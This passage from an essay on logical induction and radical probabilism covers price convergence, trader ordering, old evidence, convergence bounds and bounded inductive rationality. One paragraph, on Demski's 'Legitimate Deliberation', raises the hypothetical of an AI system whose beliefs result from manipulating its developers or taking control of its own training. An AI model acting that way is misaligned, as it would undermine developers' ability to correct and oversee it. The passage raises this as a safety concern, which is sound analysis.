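The theorem applies only to the limit. On a particular day, a logical inductor may give φ a price of 0 and later raise it, which neither conditioning nor Jeffrey conditioning allows. The criterion permits this because it rules out only unbounded losses.

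An agent can give every finite run of tosses a positive probability and still not learn from them. If she treats the tosses as independent and fair, she gives n heads in a row probability 1/2ⁿ, which is always positive, but even after a million heads her probability for another is one half. To learn, she needs a stronger property, uniform non-dogmatism. Under this property, if a program can list a set of sentences that are jointly consistent with the theory, then there is a positive number c such that P∞ gives every sentence in the set probability at least c. If the nth sentence is "the first n tosses all land heads", its limiting probability is at least c however large n is.

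It follows that enough heads will make her expect more. Given n heads so far, the limiting probability of another is

P∞(first n + 1 tosses all heads) / P∞(first n tosses all heads)

Suppose c is 0.01. Each time this ratio is below 0.9, the probability of an unbroken run falls by more than a tenth. After 44 such falls it would be below 0.01, so there can be at most 43. From some point on, she is always at least 90 per cent confident that the next toss will land heads. The same reasoning works for any other level of confidence short of certainty.

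The proof of uniform non-dogmatism uses a series of traders. The kth spends at most $1 on k + 1 tickets, waiting until it can buy them for less than 1/(k + 1) dollars each. If there were no lower bound c, every trader in the series could buy all its tickets. In a world where all the sentences are true, the kth trader would be at least k dollars ahead. A single trader that combined suitably small shares of their bets would have limited risk and unlimited gains.

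A more general result compares the agent with the universal semimeasure, M, which comes from Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s. M gives a string of bits roughly the probability that a computer running a random program would print output beginning with that string. Strings with short programs therefore get higher probabilities. M predicts as well as any computable method, apart from a limited total amount of error, but no computer can calculate it exactly. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for some positive constant C and every finite string σ,

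P∞(σ) ≥ C × M(σ)

where P∞(σ) is the limiting probability that the first observations match σ. In terms of log loss, the agent's limiting probabilities do worse than M by at most ln(1/C) in total. If C were one in a million, this would be about 13.8, however many observations there were.

The reverse is false, because the ratio of P∞(σ) to M(σ) has no upper limit. One example is a stream of data that answers questions about computer programs. Its ith bit is 1 if the ith program prints 1 and 0 if it prints 0, and may be either if the program does anything else. No computer can generate such a stream, and M gives probability zero to observing one. P∞ gives observing one a positive probability, because a computer can run the programs and list each fixed bit when its program stops.

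For a similar reason, conditioning M on more axioms of Peano arithmetic each day does not produce a logical inductor. M's probability for the growing list of axioms approaches zero, and its conditional probabilities may then behave badly. Computable credences, like those of the agent who tried to predict the misleading prover, cannot give the whole of arithmetic a positive probability either. P∞, the limit of the agent's daily prices, can do so because it is not computable, although she can compute the prices for each day.

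On any given day, she has to use that day's prices. The theorem about growing lists lets her condition them on her observations, but only if an efficient program could have generated those observations. Ordinary coin tosses don't meet this condition. Garrabrant and colleagues say one can build a logical inductor that receives a random bit each day, but they don't give the details in their paper.

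Instead of conditioning, she could have the deductive process reveal observations along with theorems. If a program can generate the observations efficiently, both methods give a logical inductor for the theory with the observations added. The two methods may still give different prices on a given day, because the algorithm can be slow to adjust to what the deductive process reveals.

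## Does logical induction identify the source of updates?

In *Radical Probabilism*, Demski compares the beliefs of an agent who follows Jeffrey to a small particle pushed about by strong and weak forces in a fluid. Jeffrey's theory describes the particle's movements but not the fluid. Conditioning leaves a similar gap, because it takes the agent's observations as given. In the same passage, Demski says that logical induction offers "one fully detailed answer" to the question of where updates come from.

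The claim holds up well for the algorithm. Suppose the price of φ rises from 55 to 62.5 cents overnight. Somebody with the program, the deductive process and enough time could rerun both days and see which theorems had appeared, which traders had joined, how much each could spend and what each had calculated. Because the algorithm is deterministic, this record would account for the whole change. They could also withhold one theorem and rerun the second day to check whether the price still rose. Nobody can do either for the listener who recognised Gielgud's voice.

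Demski argues in the discussion below his essay that this account does not reduce to conditioning. Suppose some traders push 90-cent prices down because too few of the sentences at that price have been true. The algorithm has no step that conditions on the agent's poor record. It searches for prices at which those traders' orders balance everyone else's. The agent can't be conditioning on the full set of orders either, because the same orders may balance at several prices.

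For example, if the only trader in φ orders p − 0.5 tickets at a price of p dollars, 50 cents and $1 are both acceptable prices. An agent who thought the search equally likely to reach either price would settle on the average, 75 cents, at which the trader would buy a quarter of a ticket. To get the right answer by conditioning, she would have to condition on the new prices, which are what she was trying to find.

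### Trust in the deductive process

Jeffrey doubted that people ever learn anything from their senses with certainty. Logical induction needs a deductive process that never makes a mistake, though it doesn't need certainty from the senses. Once the process has revealed a sentence, the agent cannot later decide that the proof was faulty. A defender of conditioning can fairly object that logical induction still relies on certainty, but in the proof checker instead of the senses.

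A faulty checker could make the logical induction criterion useless. Suppose it reports that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and later that it is not. No truth assignment agrees with both sentences, so from that day on there are no plausible worlds. Exploitation depends on a trader's net worth in plausible worlds, so only the finitely many days before the contradiction count, and no trader can make an unlimited profit in that time. Every market therefore meets the criterion, including one that prices every sentence at 50 cents forever.

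One reply is that a machine-checked proof deserves this trust more than a glimpse of a cloth in dim light does. This is convincing for arithmetic, but less so when the deductive process also includes observations, because a report that a coin landed heads has to come from a camera or a person.

In February 2025, Demski proposed a more ambitious reply that treats predictions and evidence as the same kind of thing, which he calls a judgement. Some traders are like investors, who buy a ticket because they expect its price to rise. Others are like collectors, who spend money to make prices reflect what they take to be true. On this view, the deductive process is a pure collector with unlimited money, much like the rich trader in *Market Logic I*.

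Demski places "Occam traders" between the extremes. They buy tickets on sentences with short descriptions, and they profit when some of these turn out to be theorems. For the sentences that are never settled, the traders only raise prices slightly in favour of simplicity, which is useful if simplicity is a sign of truth.

Evidence can be soft in two ways on this view. A trader may push a price towards some value short of $1, and it may have only a limited amount of money to push with. Take the earlier illustration, in which a buyer orders 0.8 − p tickets on φ and a seller offers p − 0.3, and add a third trader that supplies evidence for φ:

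| Order from the evidence trader | Price of φ |
|---|---|
| None | 55 cents |
| 2 × (0.9 − p) | 72.5 cents |
| 20 × (0.9 − p) | 86.8 cents |
| 2 × (1 − p) | 77.5 cents |
| 20 × (1 − p) | 95.9 cents |

The larger the order, the closer the price comes to the evidence trader's own value.

It would be dangerous to give unlimited money to a trader that changed the prices it enforced. If it held φ at 90 cents on odd days and 10 cents on even days, others could buy at 10, sell at 90, and take 80 cents from it every two days. The deductive process never retracts a theorem, so it only moves money from traders who bet against the theorem to traders who bet on it. Demski thinks it would also be safe to give unlimited money to a trader that always kept some simple sentence at 5 cents or more. But if the deductive process then refuted the sentence, no price could meet both requirements.

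This proposal removes the special boundary, but someone still has to decide how much money each source of evidence receives. Demski accepts that the deductive process counts as the truth only because people outside the system trust it. He hopes the same picture will describe philosophical argument, where an intuition is evidence for a theory but may also give way to other intuitions. A reader objected that philosophy has no proofs to correct its starting points, so people who begin with different intuitions could reach different conclusions, even about questions that seem to have objective answers.

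### The order of the list

A conditioner's prior probabilities and observations determine all her later beliefs. The logical induction algorithm starts with something similar to a prior, a list of traders and a weight for each.

Suppose the buyer comes first in the list and the seller second, so that their total weights are 1/2 and 1/4. If nobody else trades in φ and neither is close to its limit, the price must satisfy

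½ × (0.8 − p) = ¼ × (p − 0.3)

which gives about 63 cents. If we swap their places, it is about 47. The algorithm gives no reason for preferring either order. Demski admits in *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025) that simple theories of rationality tend to have this problem. Solomonoff's theory of prediction, for example, does not specify which universal computer should run the random programs.

The best reply is that the guarantees don't depend on the order, because every efficient trader has some positive weight wherever it is in the list. An agent who updates by conditioning often depends more on happening to start with a suitable prior. Demski's Jeffrey describes a coin that lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, with each run five times as long as the last. If an agent treats the tosses as independent and initially thinks all frequencies of heads are equally likely,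 her forecasts will swing between roughly 17 and 83 per cent forever.

The defender of conditioning can add a hypothesis about long runs, but Jeffrey's character can then think of another coin. Demski isn't sure who would win this exchange, but suspects that any prior that always converges will be either very crude or impossible to compute. Jeffrey adds that no agent's hypotheses can include the whole real world. Two rock-paper-scissors players cannot both predict each other perfectly, since each would use the prediction to win. The defender answers that they can at least learn to treat each other's moves as random, which is the best hypothesis available. Jeffrey replies that convergence isn't guaranteed without a best hypothesis.

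In a logical inductor, a trader can profit from a price's repeated swings without a theory of why they happen. This makes the list of traders less demanding than a prior over complete hypotheses. But the list must contain every efficient strategy, and a defender of conditioning could ask for an equally broad prior.

The reply therefore answers the objection only for long-run behaviour. The price on a particular day can depend on the order in which the traders are listed, and the difference may be permanent for a sentence that arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove. A full explanation of why φ is priced at 63 cents today must include the fact that someone listed the buyer before the seller.

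### What a new theory gains from old evidence

The problem of old evidence shows how these weights differ from prior probabilities. Suppose a trader bets according to some theory. The theory would have given a probability of 0.9 to each of 20 sentences that the market priced at 50 cents, and all 20 have since been proved in arithmetic. If the trader had started with $1 and followed the Kelly rule, each bet would have multiplied its money by 1.8, and it would now have about $127,000.

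If the algorithm admits this trader only after the 20 proofs, the trader earns nothing for them, because it joins without any past profits. If market prices already reflect the proofs, the 20 sentences cost nearly $1 each, so buying them would gain little. At first, the trader's influence depends only on its place in the list. For example, the copies of the tenth trader can together lose at most about a fifth of a cent after weighting.

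Someone who updates by conditioning, and who had included the same theory in her prior, would have raised its probability with each proof. If she thought of the theory only after seeing the proofs, she would face the problem of old evidence, which Garber tried to solve.

Old evidence can still affect market prices through a trader's program. The program can run the deductive process, test a theory on sentences that are already settled, and bet on the theory's new predictions only if the theory passes. The price of an open question may then move on the day this trader joins, even though the only new event is a program's comparison of a theory with known facts. This describes fairly well what Einstein did with Mercury's orbit.

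The market can also learn how reliable such tests are. Over time, a trader might always bet on the new theories that explain the most old facts. If these theories also tend to predict well, the trader will make money and can place larger bets on the next one. If they don't, the trader will use up its allowance. It does not get paid for the old facts, however well a theory explains them.

The algorithm does not pay traders for old successes because its list of traders includes programs with a table of past answers built in. For 20 true-or-false questions there are about a million possible tables, and one of them must match the record perfectly. If the algorithm paid for that match, the program with that table would become rich without being any better at predicting the next answer. A conditioner guards against such hypotheses by giving them low prior probabilities, while the algorithm makes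 traders risk money on new questions.

In *Radical Probabilism*, Demski credits an earlier essay of his own with explaining why predictions made in advance matter, which he thinks Bayesian theory fails to do adequately. But he says the essay left aspects of the old evidence problem open, and the logical induction algorithm also leaves some open. When a trader with a beautiful explanation of 20 known facts joins the market, it initially gets no more credit than one that has memorised them, unless another trader can tell the two apart. Scientists usually draw that distinction without waiting for new predictions. Garrabrant and colleagues' claim that logical inductors solve the problem only in a weak sense seems about right.

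### Whether traders explain the prices of every logical inductor

In the logical induction algorithm, traders' orders determine the prices, but the logical induction criterion requires only that no efficient trader can exploit the prices. A reasoner might meet the criterion while setting its prices by some quite different method, in which case traders would not explain its updates.

Wentworth answers a version of this worry in *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* (2019). The answer is modelled on a kind of theorem that decision theorists want, according to which anyone whose choices meet certain conditions can be represented as maximising expected utility. Wentworth claims that every logical inductor, however it works, has exactly the same prices as some market containing all the efficient traders.

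The proof adds one more trader, M, which takes the opposite side of every other trader's orders. If the others buy three tickets on φ, M sells three, so the orders always balance. M loses what the others gain, but because the prices come from a logical inductor, no efficient trader can make unlimited profits. M's losses therefore have a limit, and M can keep trading forever if its allowance is larger than that limit.

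This argument works for one efficient trader but doesn't automatically extend to all of them. Wentworth requires the traders' total budget to be finite, which limits their combined losses. But M loses what the other traders gain, and although each trader's gains have a limit, there may be no single limit that covers them all. If the kth trader could gain up to 4^k dollars and had a weight of 2^(−k), the weighted gains could reach $2, $4, $8 and so on, and M could lose without limit. We can repair the argument by choosing smaller weights, such as 8^(−k), once we know how much each trader can gain. The theorem is then true for some weighting of the traders, but the weights must be chosen for the particular prices.

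M is also a strange participant. Suppose the inductor prices φ at 55 cents and the only other trader orders 0.8 − p tickets at a price of p dollars. If M always places the opposite order, as in Wentworth's proof, it orders p − 0.8, and the two orders balance at every price, not just at 55 cents. To single out 55 cents, M would have to order something like 0.3 − p, and we can only find 0.3 by starting from the price we wanted to explain. No efficient trader could single out the inductor's price for every sentence, because those prices take longer than polynomial time to compute.

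Wentworth accepts that there is a "huge degree of freedom" in the choice of M, and that a logical inductor need not simulate a market. The theorem describes prices but not the process that produced them. Similarly, any change of belief can be written as a Jeffrey update on the finest partition, provided one already knows the new beliefs. So traders explain the updates of Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, but we can't infer that they explain the updates of every reasoner who meets the criterion.

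### One standard, many procedures

The criterion describes a result, so many procedures can satisfy it, including versions of the algorithm that order the traders differently. Logical inductors therefore share no single source of updates. Demski calls logical induction *one* detailed answer, which allows for this.

A critic in another discussion with Demski complained more sharply that the criterion contributes nothing to the answer. Judging an agent by whether efficient bookmakers can exploit her is fair presumably because an agent can realistically learn, in the long run, whatever an efficient computation can discover. But we believe that because we have an algorithm that does it. The critic concluded that one could have skipped the bookmakers and asked what an agent can realistically know.

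Demski answered that the criterion came first, that finding it was the hard part, and that the algorithm followed soon after. This shows that betting arguments were useful for discovering the algorithm, but not that they are part of the explanation. His stronger point is that the criterion implies all of the algorithm's many attractive properties, such as convergence and freedom from lasting bias. Without the criterion, there would be no apparent reason for these properties to occur together.

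A market can also satisfy the criterion with beliefs it didn't learn. Suppose a deductive process reveals one bit a day from a sequence that some program can generate. A programmer who knows the sequence could build the correct bits into a market from the start. The market could then be a logical inductor for that deductive process, even though its beliefs about the sequence came from the programmer.

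One way to close the loophole is to require a single procedure that works for every deductive process. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm meets this stricter requirement because it takes the deductive process as an input. A procedure with the programmer's answers built in would have to abandon them when the deductive process contradicted them. Several procedures would still meet the requirement, but all of them would have to learn from the deductive process's output.

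### Which thinking to trust

Knowing where a belief came from is not enough to decide whether to trust it. A pharmacologist might trace every step by which a pill makes someone certain of a falsehood. Demski's radical probabilist would not trust the new belief, because it did not come from what Demski calls a virtuous epistemic process.

In the essay's comments, a reader asked whether this follows from the axioms of radical probabilism, or whether an agent could trust whatever she happened to believe next. Demski conceded that it doesn't follow. He had offered what he saw as the sensible interpretation of the axioms, and thought the point needed more work.

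Logical induction makes the idea more precise. An inductor comes to trust the later prices that its program defines, but it need not trust whatever its computer displays tomorrow, because a cosmic ray might flip a bit in the memory. But as Demski's critic pointed out, an inductor does not know which program it is, or that anyone is running it. It may come to trust its own program just as it might come to trust any other reliable program. Demski agreed that this was a philosophical problem but thought one could set it aside for now.

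The reader's question also raised whether one logical inductor should trust another. Someone suggested that an inductor would regard any process that meets the criterion as virtuous, at least if that process had run for longer. Demski disagreed. He said that two inductors will eventually have reason to trust each other about empirical matters on which they get enough feedback, though he admitted relying on an unpublished theorem. But he saw no reason for one inductor to defer to another on sentences that arithmetic cannot settle, even if the other had run for far longer.

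Suppose one inductor's price for such a sentence has settled near 30 cents and another's near 70. No theorem will ever show that either price was wrong. If the first inductor learns the second's price, its own price may not move closer, because worlds where the sentence is true and worlds where it is false both remain plausible. Two agents could therefore each meet the criterion, know each other's opinions, and disagree about mathematics forever.

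Demski has also said that a virtuous epistemic process simply is a logical inductor. That may explain why an agent should trust her own later prices, but it can't be a general test of whom to trust, given what he says about undecidable sentences.

In *Legitimate Deliberation*, Demski separates the beliefs an agent trusts from the ones she ought to trust. Alice *endorses* Bob's opinion about x if, on the supposition that his probability for x lies between a and b, her own does too:

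P_Alice(x | a ≤ P_Bob(x) ≤ b) lies between a and b

Jeffrey's theory requires an agent to endorse her own later opinions in this sense, and a logical inductor satisfies a slightly weaker version. Demski now thinks even the weaker version is unrealistic for people. He would not defer to his opinion a year from now about what he ate for lunch yesterday, because he will have forgotten. Nobody should defer to what they will think when drunk or exhausted.

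Demski uses *legitimacy* for the quality that makes reasoning worth endorsing. Its signs include logical validity, few and simple assumptions, separate lines of argument that reach the same conclusion, and a conclusion that nobody was aiming at from the start. Resistance to Dutch books is only one of dozens of such signs. He suspects that no simple theory will capture them all, though he says he is open to one.

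Demski's main concern in the essay is artificial intelligence. Suppose a system endorsed all its future beliefs, and its developers could change those beliefs by further training. If the system expected its developers to conclude that it should shut down immediately, it would already agree and shut down. But it would just as readily endorse beliefs that resulted from manipulating the developers or taking control of its training. Demski therefore wants such a system to endorse its future beliefs selectively, according to how legitimate it expects them to be. One reader replied that people have conflicting ideas of legitimacy, and that the result of using those ideas to resolve the conflict could depend on where one starts.

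## What guarantees in the limit say about a single update

Suppose a logical inductor raises its price for φ from 55 to 62.5 cents overnight. The theorems on calibration and expected updates don't establish whether that change was right, because they describe the inductor's prices as the number of days grows without limit, while a decision made today has to rely on today's prices.

### Arbitrary prices for a million days

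Garrabrant and colleagues make the problem precise with a theorem they call closure under finite perturbations. If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is.

An agent could price "1+1=2" at $0 and "1+1=3" at $1 for a million days, and set her other prices by rolling dice. On day 1,000,001 she switches to the prices the algorithm would have reached by then, and follows it from then on. A trader that took a free ticket on "1+1=2" and sold a ticket on "1+1=3" for $1 each day before the switch would be about $2 million ahead. But its later profits are bounded, so it has not exploited her, and she is a logical inductor.

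To prove this, suppose some trader did exploit her. We can turn it into a trader that exploits the algorithm's own prices, which is impossible. Copying the trader's program may not be enough, because its orders can refer to old prices. For example, each day it might buy a number of tickets on φ equal to φ's price in dollars on day 1. If φ cost 40 cents in her market that day and 10 cents in the algorithm's, the copy would buy a tenth of a ticket where the original bought four tenths. We can fix this by writing her prices for the first million days into the copy as constants. There are only finitely many of these numbers, so the copy is still efficient.

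From day 1,000,001 the two traders place the same orders at the same prices, so in any world their net worths differ by no more than a fixed amount left over from the earlier days. A fixed amount can't make an unlimited profit limited or a limited loss unlimited, so if the original exploits her prices, the copy exploits the algorithm's.

The theorem also applies to an agent who follows the algorithm on every day except one, when she lowers the price of φ from 55 cents to 5 for no reason. The criterion therefore doesn't rule out any single update, however bad. A finite record of prices also can't show whether someone is a logical inductor, because the prices that follow could either satisfy the criterion or violate it.

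The same gap affects another result of Garrabrant and colleagues, that logical inductors learn to recognise theorems in a timely manner. If an efficient program can list a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if its proof arrives much later. But an agent can satisfy this after pricing the first million theorems at $0. The result guarantees that she will eventually price these theorems near $1 without waiting for their proofs, but it gives no bound on how long that will take.

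This looseness is useful inside the theory. In the proof that conditional prices form a logical inductor, the price of the condition may be too close to 0 on finitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues replace that price with $1 on those days and use closure under finite perturbations to show that nothing important has changed.

### Running time and rates of convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm a "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" account of logical uncertainty. It wastes computation and has no way to choose what to reason about next, and its guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how fast it converges.

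*Logical Induction* doesn't give a running time either. The time depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries prices, and the paper leaves both orders open because its definitions were chosen for clarity, not speed. The search for prices alone would usually take far too long. If the firm trades ten sentences and the search considers only whole cents, there are 101^10 possible price lists, or about 10^20. Whole cents also soon become too coarse, because on day 30 the prices must keep the firm from gaining even a ten-millionth of a cent.

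Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long an inductor takes to compute each day's prices and how many days the prices take to approach their limits, but they leave it to others to quantify. In an extreme case, someone could run the algorithm for only n² steps on day n and quote the last complete price list it has produced. These prices would converge to the same limits as before, but later. An efficient trader could also compute them in advance and exploit the market by betting on sentences about its own prices, such as χₙ, so the slowed-down market would no longer be a logical inductor.

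One kind of bound is impossible for any logical inductor. Let f(φ, ε) be a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε, if φ is provable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute such an f for every sentence φ and every positive ε. If one could, it would be possible to test whether any sentence φ has a proof by running two searches side by side:

- One looks for a proof of φ.
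- The other looks for a whole number b and a day later than f(φ, 1/b) on which φ costs 1 − 1/b or less.

If φ has a proof, the first search finds it and the second never succeeds. If φ has no proof, its limiting price is below $1, so the second search succeeds. For instance, if f gives day 5,000 for a margin of one cent, and φ costs 97 cents on day 6,000, then φ has no proof. But no program can determine, for every sentence, whether it has a proof.

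Logical induction shares this weakness with a trivial reasoner that Garrabrant and colleagues describe, which gives every sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof, and then probability 1. Nobody can compute in general how long that reasoner will take to accept a theorem. The impossibility proof rules out only a bound that works for all sentences. It leaves open whether useful bounds exist for a narrower class, such as claims about digits of π, which a program can always settle.

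*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda for AI safety, notes that the theory of logical inductors does not estimate how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task, or set an upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do. The agenda treats the missing estimates as a research problem.

### What the algorithm adds to the criterion

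The criterion permits an agent whose prices are arbitrary for a million days, but the algorithm might not produce one. Once the order of the traders and of the search is fixed, the algorithm gives every sentence a definite price every day.

The algorithm's cap on each trader's winnings also holds on every day. For the kth trader's copy with an allowance of b dollars, the cap is 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars, which comes to $786,432 for the 17th trader's $1 copy. If the trader that collects free tickets on "1+1=2" is among the first 17 in the list, the algorithm can't price that sentence at 0 for a million days, because the trader's winnings would then be about $1 million, which is above the cap.

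Further down the list, the limit is too large to matter. For the 100th trader's $1 copy, it is about 8 × 10^30 dollars. This is partly because the weights halve with each place in the list. If the kth trader's weight were 1/(k(k+1)), the weights would still add up to 1 and the same argument would give a limit of

3 × k(k+1) × 2^b

which is $60,600 for the 100th trader's $1 copy. So the published algorithm is far from the best one can do.

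But we can learn little about one night's change from a limit on total profits. If φ should have stayed at 55 cents, a trader that sold one ticket at 62.5 gained 7.5 cents, which is well within any of these limits. The fact that the algorithm determines the new price doesn't show that the price was a good one.

### Conditioning from a bad start

A defender of logical induction can answer that conditioning has the same problem, because coherence puts almost no limits on a prior. An agent who conditions on every observation may still forecast rain with 99 per cent probability on each of the first million days, whatever the weather has been, and only then begin to learn from the record. Her prior is foolish but coherent, and it treats each of those early days as independent of everything else.

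The best-known guarantee for conditioning is also about the limit. Gong and colleagues (2021) discuss Joseph Doob's theorem that an agent's probability for a hypothesis converges to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false. There may be exceptions, but the agent's own prior gives them a total probability of zero. The theorem does not bound how long an agent with an arbitrary prior can take to get close to the truth.

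This answers only part of the objection. A conditioner's credences yesterday and what she learned overnight determine what her credences should be today. The logical induction criterion does not determine the prices on any particular day, even given the previous day's prices and every new theorem. The algorithm does determine each day's prices, but predicting them requires knowing the traders' programs and budgets as well as the previous prices.

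In mathematics, the conditioner has less of an advantage than she seems to. Her rule determines an update once she has probabilities for the theorems she might learn and for how they bear on everything else. Coherence would already make her certain of those theorems, so she must get the probabilities from something other than coherence.

### Smaller classes of traders

The search for prices keeps the total gain of any computable trader with continuous orders below $1, so the construction does not need to include every efficient trader. A programmer who cares about only a few kinds of mistake can therefore use a short list of traders.

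Suppose she chooses ten traders, including one that compares φ with "not not φ" and another that looks for bias among 80-cent prices. She gives each an allowance of $1 and a weight of one tenth. If one trader is X dollars ahead in some plausible world and the other nine have lost their full allowances, the firm's net worth there is X/10 − 9/10 dollars. This must be less than $1, so no trader on the list can ever be $19 or more ahead in a plausible world.

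A short list can also reduce the computation. If the firm trades a single sentence, the programmer can find its price by repeated halving. She checks whether the firm buys or sells at 50 cents, then tries 75 or 25, and after 20 steps she has narrowed the price to a range about a millionth of a dollar wide. This method doesn't carry over when the firm trades many sentences and its orders for one depend on the prices of others.

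In return, she gives up protection against any strategy the ten traders don't cover. An eleventh trader that exploited a pattern in prime numbers might profit forever. Her market would meet only a much weaker version of the criterion, and she would have to decide in advance which mistakes matter.

Another way to get explicit bounds is to assume more about where the data come from. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) does this for a problem outside logical induction, by assuming that the data come from a program that runs within a known time limit, p(t) steps for the first t pieces of data. A single simulator can then cover every such program and take only polynomially longer to run. A learner uses samples from the simulator to reduce a class of possible rules to a finite list.

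The result is an explicit bound on regret, the extra loss the learner incurs compared with a given rule from the class. Over T rounds, the learner's running time is polynomial in T^d and p(T), where d reflects how rich the class of rules is. The learner also needs a subroutine that finds a rule fitting any suitable set of data. Garrabrant and colleagues assume much less about the deductive process, only that it is computable, so it is harder to tell when their guarantees take effect.

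### A limit that more computing does not remove

With enough computing power, the algorithm could run through its early days quickly. But there are some mathematical truths it would never reach, however long it ran.

A Π₁ sentence is a claim of the form "every number has property R", where a computer can check R for any given number. Goldbach's conjecture has this form. If a Π₁ sentence is true, we might expect a reasoner's probability for it to approach 1 as she checks more and more cases without finding an exception.

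After a July 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Will Sawin and Abram Demski wrote up a result whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New report* (2014). If a computable method's probability for every true Π₁ sentence converges to 1, and the method meets some plausible coherence conditions, it must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some true Π₂ sentences. A Π₂ sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)". One example is the twin prime conjecture, which says that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2.

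"Computable" here means that a program can calculate the method's probabilities for each day, though perhaps not their limits. The conflict arises as follows:

1. Suppose a Π₂ sentence is false. Then there is some particular x for which no y works.
2. The claim that no y works for this x is a true Π₁ sentence, so its probability approaches 1. It contradicts the Π₂ sentence, whose probability must therefore approach 0.
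3. Now suppose that every *true* Π₂ sentence had a limiting probability of at least 0.01. A program could then guess each day that a Π₂ sentence is true if its current probability is above 0.005, and false otherwise.
4. For every Π₂ sentence, the program would change its guess only finitely often and end up with the right answer. Logicians have proved that no program can do this.

The argument works for any positive number in place of 0.01, so some true Π₂ sentences must have limiting probabilities arbitrarily close to 0.

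A logical inductor avoids this by not believing every true Π₁ sentence. Its limiting price for a sentence is below $1 unless the sentence is provable. Gödel proved that if arithmetic is consistent, meaning that no proof of any length leads to a contradiction, then arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The inductor's limiting price for "no contradiction ever appears" is therefore below $1. But Garrabrant and colleagues show that it learns to assign a price near $1 to the claim that no contradiction appears within any specified period, such as the next million days.

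The remaining probability belongs to worlds where a contradiction exists but no particular proof leads to it, so checking more proofs never excludes them. A mathematician who is certain that arithmetic is consistent will find this too cautious, but the alternative is to be nearly certain of some falsehoods about Π₂ sentences.

The result also applies to conditioning if a computer has to approximate the agent's credences. Garrabrant and colleagues cite it against a 2013 proposal by Marcus Hutter and others. That proposal assigns probabilities to logical sentences but has no computable approximation.

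### Testing choices instead of prices

Logical induction is a theory of belief, and its algorithm doesn't choose actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a related test to an agent that has to choose them.

In each round the agent faces a finite set of options. She picks one, estimates her reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. The agent is rational, relative to some class of hypotheses, if she meets two conditions:

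- **No overestimation.** In the long run, her average estimate is no higher than her average reward.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than her own estimate in infinitely many rounds, she must have tested it by following its recommendations. Its record is the total reward in those tests minus the total it promised, and this must fall without limit over the rounds in which she rejects it.

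Suppose that in round t she can take either the binary digit of π at position 2^t, which pays 1 or 0, or a guaranteed payment that varies by round. One hypothesis always recommends the guaranteed payment and promises exactly that amount. Because the payment always equals the promise, the hypothesis's record stays at 0, and she can reject it only finitely often. Her estimates must therefore eventually be at least as high as the guaranteed payment.

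Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If nobody can efficiently predict these digits, the hypothesis earns about 0.5 on average when she tests it, so its record rises and she can't keep rejecting it either. The same goes for a promise of 0.499. Since she may not overestimate, she has to earn what she estimates. To do that, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds, she must take the digit when the certain payment is below one half and the payment when it is above.

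The test also handles choices that refer to the agent. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and another pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and nothing otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know which option it was going to take, and would then prefer the other. Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent that meets their conditions learns to take the 0.5 almost every time, because a hypothesis that predicts a payoff of 0.5 for doing so is always correct.

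They build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid, and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance that grows without limit over time, so that none goes untested forever. The total allowance given out per round shrinks towards zero.

This agent needs much less running time than Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm. If the hypotheses take on the order of g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs only g(t) × q(t), where q can be almost any function that grows without limit, however slowly. For hypotheses that take t² steps, t² × log t is enough. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, g(t) steps alone aren't enough for the agent. The auction takes little computation partly because it doesn't have to find prices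 at which everyone's orders balance.

The class of hypotheses can also be small. It could contain only three-layer neural networks, or only programs that fit in eight megabytes. As with a short list of traders, the agent then has no guarantee against strategies outside the class.

The criterion itself is no more help with finite times than the logical induction criterion. An agent could choose at random for a million rounds and still satisfy both conditions, provided later problems don't depend on those choices, because a million rounds have no effect on a long-run average. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this. They write that a theory which told people in practice what odds to offer on Goldbach's conjecture "cannot exist", and that a rational agent may need time to learn to bet evenly on remote binary digits of π.

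Their construction guarantees more than the criterion requires. After any number of rounds, the agent's total estimates exceed her total rewards by no more than the total allowance so far. If the allowance in round t is 1/√t, the total after 10,000 rounds is just under 200, so she has overestimated by at most 0.02 a round on average. But she may have made poor choices and estimated their rewards accurately. If the ith hypothesis receives 2^(−i) of each allowance, the tenth needs about 95,000 rounds before its allowance alone can cover a bid of 0.6.
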